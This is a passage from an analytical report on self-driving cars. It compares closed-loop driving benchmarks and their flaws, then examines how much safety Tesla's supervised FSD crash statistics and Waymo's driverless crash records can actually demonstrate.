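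The policy didn't learn to manage its speed around other vehicles either. A hand-written rule capped its speed using openpilot's existing estimate of the distance to the car ahead. Without this cap, the number of scenes with front collisions rose from 15 to 76. The team never tried to teach braking in closed loop, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method could teach it.

Gao and colleagues also ran other published networks on several benchmarks, including Odyssey, which Kim and colleagues released in 2026. Odyssey tests driving with explicit navigation instructions over long routes rebuilt from real recordings.

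| Network | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM (open loop) | AlpaSim (closed loop) | Odyssey (closed loop, long routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 | 13.6 |
| openpilot, unmodified | No | 82.0 | 0.377 | 11.2 |
| TransFuser, retrained by the organisers of an AlpaSim contest | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 55.2 |
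| Lao Siji (openpilot, retrained) | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 49.4 |

DrivoR scores nearly as well as humans on NAVSIM, yet it failed half of the AlpaSim scenes. Gao and colleagues point out that some of this gap comes from the unfamiliar simulator. Odyssey is a fairer comparison because none of the models in the table trained on it directly, and the two networks with closed-loop training still lead. Both had advantages, though, since the TransFuser model received target points from the recorded route, and Lao Siji's training data came partly from the same driving logs as 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes.

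Long routes are hard because a policy must get through many hazards in a row. A policy that gets through each hazard 90% of the time will get through ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

### More data, or a different teacher

The simplest proposal for better driving is to train larger networks on more human driving. Waymo's researchers measured what this buys in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). As Wang and colleagues summarise the result, closed-loop failures follow a power law when a single design grows:

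$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

Here $\eta$ is the failure rate, $C$ is the computation spent on training, $b$ is a negative number, and $K$ is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. If $b$ were −0.2 (an invented value), ten times the computation would remove about 37% of the failures above the floor, and halving them would take 32 times the computation. Within one design, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in this way, which supports using open-loop error to guide training, but the relationship doesn't hold across different designs.

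Gao and colleagues found that longer training improved open-loop accuracy but made the driving worse. Despite the apparent contradiction, this and Waymo's result can both be true, because Gao and colleagues trained a small part of a fixed network for longer, while Waymo varied the scale of the whole network.

The expert's consistency also matters. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, ran two simulated experts through one emergency-braking scene three times each. A rule-based expert drove at the same speeds every time, while the speeds of one trained by reinforcement learning varied by about 3 metres per second between runs. UniAD and VAD had learned from the variable expert. The team replaced speed imitation in both models with a network that scores speeds for safety given nearby vehicles, red lights and stop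 signs. Bench2Drive scores rose from 45.8 to 74.3 for UniAD and from 42.4 to 75.0 for VAD.

TFv6, a network that had copied the consistent rule-based program, scored 94.7 with imitation alone and lost 2.4 points under the new method. This fits the theorem of Foster and colleagues, which gives a strong guarantee for plain imitation only when the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Human drivers are more like the variable expert, and on recordings of human driving the new method raised a related network's score on NAVSIM's harder test from 31.9 to 38.0. But some of the improvement came from the network's redesigned planning stage. In a ten-route test, the new objective lowered UniAD's score until the team changed that stage as well.

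#### Learning without a human driver

A policy can also learn to drive without human examples. In self-play, the policy controls many of the vehicles in a simulation, so it learns to deal with other drivers by meeting copies of itself. Apple researchers trained GigaFlow this way in 2025 without any human driving data. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares GigaFlow with other planners on nuPlan, a closed-loop test of 15-second scenes. These planners receive the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of camera images. In one version of the test the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the other many of them react to the car.

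| Planner | Source of its driving | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path, played back | Human | 93.53 | 80.32 |
| Flow Planner | Human recordings | 90.43 | 83.31 |
| PDM-Closed | Mostly hand-written rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 93.12 |
| GigaFlow | Self-play | Not reported | 93.80 |
| DriveRL (Xiaomi) | Reinforcement learning | 95.16 | 94.25 |

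The planner that learned from human recordings does worse here than both the planners that learned by trial and error and a rule-based program. In reactive traffic, the recorded human path stays the same whatever the other vehicles do, so its score of 80.32 doesn't measure how a person would have driven. In recorded traffic, where the comparison is fairer, DriveRL leads the human path by 1.6 points.

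DriveRL started from random behaviour. Xiaomi's team turned 922,703 recorded scenes into simulated worlds and trained the policy with penalties for serious failures such as collisions, a bonus for reaching its goal, and smaller rewards for safe, lawful and comfortable driving. They ran 196,608 worlds in parallel, with up to 22 simulated seconds per world in each of 2,400 rounds of training. This gave the policy up to 2.9 million hours of driving, or about 330 years, in 21 hours of real time. Human recordings still supplied the starting scenes and the goals.

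DriveRL cannot drive a real car because it needs exact positions that no camera provides. The team therefore trained a camera-based network, DriveZero, to imitate DriveRL's paths. On NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 after training on extra simulated scenes. HUGSIM, built from real recordings, is a closed-loop simulator, meaning that the car's decisions affect what it encounters next. There, the version trained on the extra scenes scored 46.6 out of 100. Gao and colleagues measured 46.0 for Lao Siji and 46.1 for WA-JEPA on the same benchmark. DriveZero's human-level score on NAVSIM therefore did not translate into a clear lead in closed-loop driving.

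Nearly all of these camera-based systems still use imitation, but the successful ones imitate more than recordings of human driving. TFv6 copies a rule-based program, DriveZero copies a policy that learned by trial and error, and Lao Siji copies corrections for positions it reached itself. Most of the gains beyond a decent starting point come from these better teachers or from scoring the consequences of a plan. Both depend on detailed lane maps, an agreed list of offences and simulators full of recorded traffic, which developers already have for roads. Reinforcement learning would also work in a kitchen, but somebody would first have to build the simulated kitchens and decide what counts as a mistake.

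### Flaws in the tests

Closed-loop benchmarks can also give credit for driving that a network didn't do. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the steering a network has planned and aims at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half the frames. When the team removed this feature in a ten-route test, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and its successfully completed routes fell from three to none. VAD's score barely changed. A program that used no camera input, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered toward the route points scored 48.6 under the default rules, close to both networks. AD-MLP had exposed the same weakness in nuScenes, an open-loop test.

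Another flaw lowered the scores. In training, the route point lay about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test UniAD received points that were typically about 65 metres away. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. Overall, the default rules had made UniAD's score too high and VAD's too low.

The comfort score was even worse, because its formula counted almost any movement as uncomfortable, so a car earned points mainly by standing still. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary.

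These errors don't undermine the high driving scores of newer networks, since only UniAD and VAD, out of the eight, used the default controller. But researchers often measure their improvements against those two. Ten routes is also a small sample, and Wang and colleagues report that scores vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

The way simulated traffic moves can distort a policy's score. In DriveE2E, AlpaSim and much of HUGSIM, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. A policy can cut in front of another car without making it brake, which rewards aggression. Replayed traffic can also penalise caution. Gao and colleagues made their policy stop and wait exactly as the human had, but the score didn't improve, because a car that set off slightly late could be hit by a replayed vehicle behind it. Reactive traffic often follows a simple car-following rule. Xiaomi's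 team found that self-play hardly improved DriveRL's nuPlan score and blamed this on the rule, though they still use self-play for the version they put in real cars.

Scenes rebuilt from a car's own recordings also leave out whatever its cameras couldn't see, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked van. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues deleted the road users hidden from the test car in their intersection scenes. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, although an older network's score fell.

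Each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes is about 150 metres long, according to *iPad* (2025), a paper on another driving network, so the whole benchmark is about 33 kilometres of driving. Each route has one hazard, drawn from 44 scripted types. TFv6 completes 82% of the routes without an offence. At that rate, it would handle ten such hazards in a row about 14% of the time. Hazards are much rarer on real streets, so this figure doesn't predict a crash rate.

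It doesn't measure broad generalization either, because developers know all 44 types and can train for them. Running a policy on a benchmark its developers never used is a better check, and retraining in AlpaSim raised openpilot's HUGSIM score from 18.2 to 46.0. But HUGSIM's scenes were also selected by people, from camera recordings of drives through city streets. Only driving on public roads exposes a policy to situations that nobody has chosen.

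## Road records of driver assistance, and how much safety they can prove

Serious crashes are so rare on public roads that a car has to cover an enormous distance before its record proves much about safety.

### How many miles a proof takes

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out makes this chance exactly 5%:

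$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

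Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true death rate is 20% below the human one, a fleet needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate is only 5% lower, the fleet needs 215 billion, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from luck. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a fleet could demonstrate a 20% improvement in 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. But a car that avoids minor crashes well could still be bad at avoiding the rare ones that kill people.

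These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human death rate were fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because carmakers improved their designs.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Early in 2026, Tesla's customers averaged more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). At that pace they cover 11 billion miles in about 18 months, so distance is no longer the obstacle for supervised driving. But these miles measure the car and driver together, on the roads and days when the driver chose to switch the software on.

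### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that after a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014, he thought the technology was very close. He now says that driving has a very large gap between demonstration and product, because the consequences of failure are so severe. He calls closing that gap a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

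Karpathy did not say what the percentages count. If they count miles, a car with two nines needs help in one mile out of a hundred. It would get through a five-mile demonstration without help 95% of the time, which is why Karpathy says demonstrations don't impress him. American drivers covered about 92 million miles per death in 2013, which is nearly eight nines. At two or three nines every five years, eight nines would take 13 to 20 years. This is only a rough guide, since most software failures would not kill anybody, but it shows how a car can look nearly finished for many years.

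Each additional nine of reliability is harder to verify, even if it is no harder to achieve. By the rule of $3/n$, confirming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles. Waymo's scaling result implies an even steeper increase in computation. With the invented exponent of −0.2 used earlier, cutting failures tenfold by enlarging the network alone would take 100,000 times as much computation.

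Karpathy also says that once people use a product, developers find "different pockets of behavior that need patching". If developers reach the later nines that way, much of a car's final reliability will come from fixes that would be useless to a kitchen robot.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla publishes the largest record of supervised driving. According to Teslarati, it reported in February 2026 that cars with FSD engaged had 830 major collisions in 4.39 billion miles, or about one every 5.3 million miles. A major collision is one that fires the airbags or another single-use restraint. People driving Teslas by hand, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had one about every 2.2 million miles. Tesla estimated one every 660,000 miles for all vehicles in the United States, which makes FSD look eight times safer.

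The comparison with all American vehicles is the weakest of these. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own airbag crashes but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to fire an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator, redid an earlier Tesla comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, which reduced Tesla's claimed advantage from ten times the distance between crashes to about three times. Even that figure compares Teslas, which average 4.1 years old, with a national fleet that averages 12.8 years and often lacks modern safety equipment.

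Tesla acknowledges that its national estimate depends on assumptions. The federal databases it uses do not split crashes between highways and other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla used the split from its own manually driven cars. It argues that the fairest comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD. This is reasonable, because that comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age and uses the same crash sensors for both groups.

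Tesla gave European regulators a fuller version of that comparison. The table shows North American figures from Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard for January to October 2025. All the manually driven cars in the table have active safety features.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
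| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, FSD's crash rate was 61% lower. But highways have far fewer crashes per mile, and FSD drove a larger share of its miles on them than manual drivers did. If people had driven manually on FSD's mix of roads, at the manual rates in the table, they would have had a major collision every 2.5 million miles instead of every 2 million. Compared with that adjusted rate, FSD's crash rate was 49% lower.

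Part of the remaining advantage may come from when people choose to use the system. Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid using assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Tesla says it does not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations, not causal estimates.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that nine-tenths of the miles on urban collectors are easy, with 0.4 major collisions per million miles, and one-tenth are hard, with 4. The average is then 0.76, the manual rate in the table. If FSD were exactly as safe as a person in both conditions, but drivers always switched it off for the hard miles, its rate would be 0.4, almost the same as its actual 0.383. If drivers switched it off for only half of the hard miles, its rate would be about 0.59, an advantage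 of 22%. Selection could therefore account for the whole gap on these roads, but only if hard miles are much more dangerous and drivers almost always switch FSD off for them.

The trend over time is better evidence of improvement. On urban collectors, FSD's rate of major collisions fell 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. People also used FSD for a larger share of their city driving in 2025, which suggests they weren't becoming choosier about when to engage it. On highways, FSD's rate rose 17%, a change small enough to be chance. Tesla also says drivers now disengage the system less often, but the study it cites covers driver fatigue and gives no disengagement rates.

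#### Supervised driving on new ground

Supervised driving in new places tests generality more directly than another billion miles on familiar roads would. Wayve's claim to have moved quickly from British to American roads is the most striking of this kind, but it does not show how long the system could have driven without help in either country.

In Tesla's European tests, its engineers drove about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and reported no collisions caused by its performance. By the rule of $3/n$, that record rules out only rates above one collision every 264,000 miles, about seven times the major-collision rate of manually driven Teslas in North America. The engineers also logged more than 230,000 encounters with things like crosswalks and traffic lights on fixed routes in six cities. FSD passed 98.9% of the roundabout tests and 99.9% of the tests of yielding to cyclists,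 with no safety-critical failures. In Karpathy's terms, that is about two nines for roundabouts and three for cyclists. Because the routes were fixed, the company could prepare for them.

Customers have since driven 65 million kilometres with FSD in five European countries. Tesla says they had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual drivers (reported in Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla FSD Supervised is 5.2x safer than manual driving*). If the claim concerns major collisions, the numbers are very small. At the North American rate, manual drivers would have about 20 over that distance, so a fivefold reduction would leave about four.

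### Crash reports and investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla reported a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the same records. These counts combine FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and they grow as people drive more miles.

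NHTSA does not collect those miles, so its reports alone cannot yield a crash rate. Two US senators complained about this in a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also objected that Tesla blacks out the details of its crashes, that it attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, and that a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications may send Tesla no data.

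A rough check suggests that Tesla's crash count is not wildly wrong despite these gaps. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, found 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployment in the federal records for January to September 2026. If customers drove 20 million FSD miles a day throughout that period, there was one such crash every 5.7 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure despite the longer reporting window. The true mileage was probably higher, but some crashes may be missing from the records. Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles, partly because customers now use FSD more in cities. Off-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in a year. At Tesla's 2025 rates, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%.

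NHTSA's investigations show more about the kinds of mistakes the software makes. In October 2025 the agency opened a probe of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after receiving 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Another investigation covers at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which fog, sun glare or similar conditions kept the cameras from seeing properly. These are failures of basic perception and rule-following, although 58 reports is a small number for billions of miles of driving, even allowing for unreported violations.

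Nine former Tesla workers who labelled training videos gave Reuters similar accounts, describing clips of cars that failed to stop for school buses, gave motorcyclists too little room or hit animals without braking. Reuters did not see the clips, and such workers see a disproportionate share of failures because finding them is part of the job. Their accounts are therefore evidence of the kinds of mistakes FSD makes but give little indication of how often it makes them.

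### What the person at the wheel contributes

A supervised car has a serious crash only when the software, the driver or another road user makes a dangerous mistake and nobody corrects it in time. Leaving aside crashes that start with a human mistake, the crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous software errors multiplied by the chance that the driver fails to catch one. Road records give only the product, so frequent software errors that drivers usually catch could produce the same crash rate as rare errors that drivers often miss.

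In Tesla's 2025 data, cars with FSD had one major collision every 5 million miles. If drivers prevented 90% of the major collisions the software would otherwise have caused, the software alone would have had one every 500,000 miles, and if they prevented 99%, one every 50,000 miles. Teslas driven manually on the same mix of roads would have had one every 2.5 million miles. The software alone is therefore safer than a manual driver only if drivers supervising FSD prevent fewer than about half of the collisions it would cause. If half of FSD's recorded collisions were caused by others and unavoidable, that threshold rises to about two-thirds.

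Tesla makes the same point when it defends the system to regulators. On its dashboard, it writes that FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" and credits the combination of software, driver monitoring and a driver who can take over. That is a sound argument for selling a Level 2 system, but it also means that the crash figures cannot show how safely the software would drive on its own.

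#### Interventions

Counting how often drivers intervene would help separate the driver's contribution to safety from the system's. Tesla tracks the distance driven between interventions but does not publish it regularly. Reuters reports that two large screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the figure, which a former employee said "would go up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. Some owners log their own drives and pool the results, but they are volunteers, and each decides what counts as a critical intervention.

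Even a complete count of takeovers would be hard to interpret. Drivers take over to avoid a crash, but also when the car is slow or in the wrong lane, and inattentive drivers take over less often, however badly the car drives. Developers can replay a recorded takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Google's self-driving project was analysing its test drives this way by 2015, and the same analysis of Tesla's fleet would be far more informative than the fleet's crash rate.

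#### Attention

Drivers may also get worse at catching errors as the software improves. Someone whose car makes a dangerous mistake every week has good reason to watch the road. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, an average American driver sees about one a year and gets used to nothing going wrong in between. Suppose better software cuts dangerous errors tenfold, but the share that drivers miss rises from 1% to 5%. The crash rate then only halves.

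The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2024 that drivers using Volvo's Level 2 system were much more likely to do other things, such as check a phone, than when driving unaided. The same year, it found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking clearly does. Its crash studies covered simpler systems than today's FSD, so they do not refute Tesla's figures, but they suggest that steering for the driver adds less safety than the emergency features sold in the same cars.

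Tesla's own data, by contrast, suggest that drivers stay attentive while using FSD. FSD made 513 million lane changes over two months in late 2025, and Tesla's monitoring system had warned the driver in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5% of them. On highways, the system detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD as without it. But it warns drivers only after a lapse has lasted long enough, so it misses shorter ones, and 2.5% is still about 13 million lane changes with a recently distracted driver. The fatigue figures have the same selection problem as the crash rates, since tired people may drive at different times and use FSD differently.

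NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and in 2023 Tesla issued a recall that strengthened its attention warnings. The agency is now investigating whether that was enough. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD. Six months later it had not allowed this. A texting driver would catch far fewer of the system's errors, so crash figures from attentive drivers would be a poor guide to whether texting was safe.

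### Can driver assistance grow into autonomy?

Tesla expects its supervised system to improve until it no longer needs the driver, and in October 2026 it was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Waymo considers this route a mistake. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it becomes autonomous "a false summit".

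The best argument for Tesla is the size of its fleet. Its customers drive 20 million miles a day, so they cover Waymo's driverless total of 200 million miles in ten days. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear about twice in Waymo's record and about every five days in Tesla's, where the driver would often show the correct response. Tesla doesn't have to pay these drivers or confine them to a few cities. Crash rates on city streets have fallen as the fleet has grown. Karpathy, who no longer works at Tesla and says he loves riding in Waymo's cars, thinks Tesla's approach is much more scalable.

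Waymo argues that some failures appear only when nobody is there to prevent them, and that supervising humans may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations. In the earlier example of the double-parked van, a supervising driver who gets impatient nudges the accelerator or takes the wheel, and the recording of the car's own behaviour ends there. Without a driver, the car might wait behind the van for ten minutes while a bus blocks the road behind it, and someone would have to design what happens next. Drivers also keep the hardest situations out of the record by never switching the system on in them. Simulation can estimate what a car would have done after a takeover, but it cannot recover a problem that the driver prevented without noticing.

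This argument proves less than Waymo's phrase suggests. It gives good reason to think that a company needs driverless miles before it can trust a driverless car, but it doesn't show that a company can't reach that stage by starting from driver assistance. Google's own project, which became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with trained operators ready to take over. Unlike Tesla, Google was designing its cars to do without a driver and had professionals supervise them. Waymo also insists on lidar, radar and an independent system that checks every path the main network proposes. If Tesla's approach fails, the cause could therefore be its reliance on cameras rather than its use of customers as supervisors.

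Waymo also stands to gain from its argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt favour a company with a long head start in driverless testing. Axios concludes that Waymo's experience gives its view weight but does not settle the debate. Tesla has an equally obvious interest in the opposite conclusion, since it has sold millions of cars on the promise that better software will make them autonomous.

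Tesla's preparations before it removed drivers from some of its taxis partly support Waymo's position. Musk had described the system as a "generalized AI solution" that needed no detailed local maps. But former employees told Reuters that for months before the 2025 launch in Austin, staff filmed the service area and labelled its traffic lights, signs and other features so that the software could learn those particular streets. The labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300. One former employee said of the car's training for its restricted zone, "You can't get creative outside of that." Because of this preparation, success in Austin cannot show that the same software would be safe without a driver in a city it had never seen. The preparation does not show that the underlying network lacks general driving ability, since a careful company would prepare anyway. Tesla also plans to confine unsupervised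 driving in customers' cars to the taxi zones, so success there would be limited evidence for the same reason.

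## Road records of cars with no driver

Driverless miles avoid the main difficulty with Tesla's supervised miles, because nobody is at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. Waymo has the most detailed public record of such miles. On its safety page, it reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver, through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

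| Type of crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes over this distance, and the benchmark predicts about 1,024 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. A count as small as three could be low by luck. But even if the true average were nearly nine, the top of the usual 95% range for that count, Waymo's rate would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

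The counts include crashes that other people caused, and the pattern across crash types suggests that these now make up much of the total. Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark, and 96% fewer with other vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do little to prevent, were only 48% below the benchmark and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

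### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's own researchers built the benchmark. They started with state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where the service runs. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, so freeways are excluded.

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is like the per-driver rate, because it includes every crash that one of the fleet's cars is in. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the smaller number makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

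NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers next raise the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary from city to city. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction.

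Finally, the researchers adjust for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. If people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and one-tenth of human driving is downtown, the city's average is 2.4. A taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4. The adjustment does not cover time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark understates how often people would crash driving the same hours.

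Driverless cars are compared with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Differences in vehicle age were a serious flaw in Tesla's national comparison. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, addresses this problem. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore account for very little of the difference. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

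Waymo's cars also often travel with nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars cannot explain most of the gap.

### Outside checks

In 2025 a peer-reviewed journal published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which applied the method to eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes the case numbers so that anyone can repeat the calculation, but the mileage is the company's own figure.

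The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose researchers handled the problem of unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and read the remaining 977 incident descriptions. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have told the police. They dropped incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving. They judged 78% of the remaining 736 too minor to report to the police.

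Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was clearly the main cause of five of the 64 crashes and possibly the main cause of another five. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

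Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues used average human rates for whole urban areas and did not adjust for where in each area the cars drove.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough test of Waymo's benchmark. If we raise the institute's human injury rates by Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, they come to 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 is more than three times the institute's corrected rate of 1.87. Some of that gap may come from different years and boundaries, but most of it probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for driving in the crowded parts of the city. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it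 the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be about 64%, compared with the 90% Waymo reports.

In July 2026 the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues restrict the finding to Waymo and the places they studied. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes the mileage data needed.

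Waymo's record is evidence about one company's engineering and much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. Cruise, a rival taxi service, also operated at Level 4 in San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues classed 35% of its reported incidents as serious enough to tell the police about, compared with 18% of Waymo's. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both the Cruise and Uber programmes ended.

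### Outcomes too rare to judge

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to tell its rate from the human one. In the institute's data, human drivers in those cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, its cars would have been in about three. But human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time, so a count of three would not settle whether Waymo's rate is lower.

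Simulation can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software does not make the mistakes that caused those deaths, but not whether it makes mistakes that no human driver in Chandler had made.

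The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and snow, because the cities in the record get hardly any. This limits what the comparison shows about general ability, since a system could be excellent on dry city streets and poor on an icy freeway.

### What bounds the service

By November 2026 Waymo was carrying riders in 15 metropolitan areas, but the 271 million miles came from only five of them. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo tests on closed courses and then in stages on public roads before opening a new area.

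In California, state regulators have to approve the map that sets these limits. A map of the northern part of the state, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), marks an extension that the Department of Motor Vehicles allowed in November 2025. The commission decides who may charge fares for driverless rides, and its approvals can be slow. The CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing on 14 August, six and a half months after the company submitted it. The edge of the service area therefore depends partly on when regulators approve filings, and the cars may be able to handle some streets outside it.

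Inside the area, Waymo relies on detailed maps it made in advance. Waymo says its cars use the map as one more input, like a sensor, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a detour. It also says the maps speed up the testing it must do before opening a service, so that cars can carry riders without a driver from the first trip.

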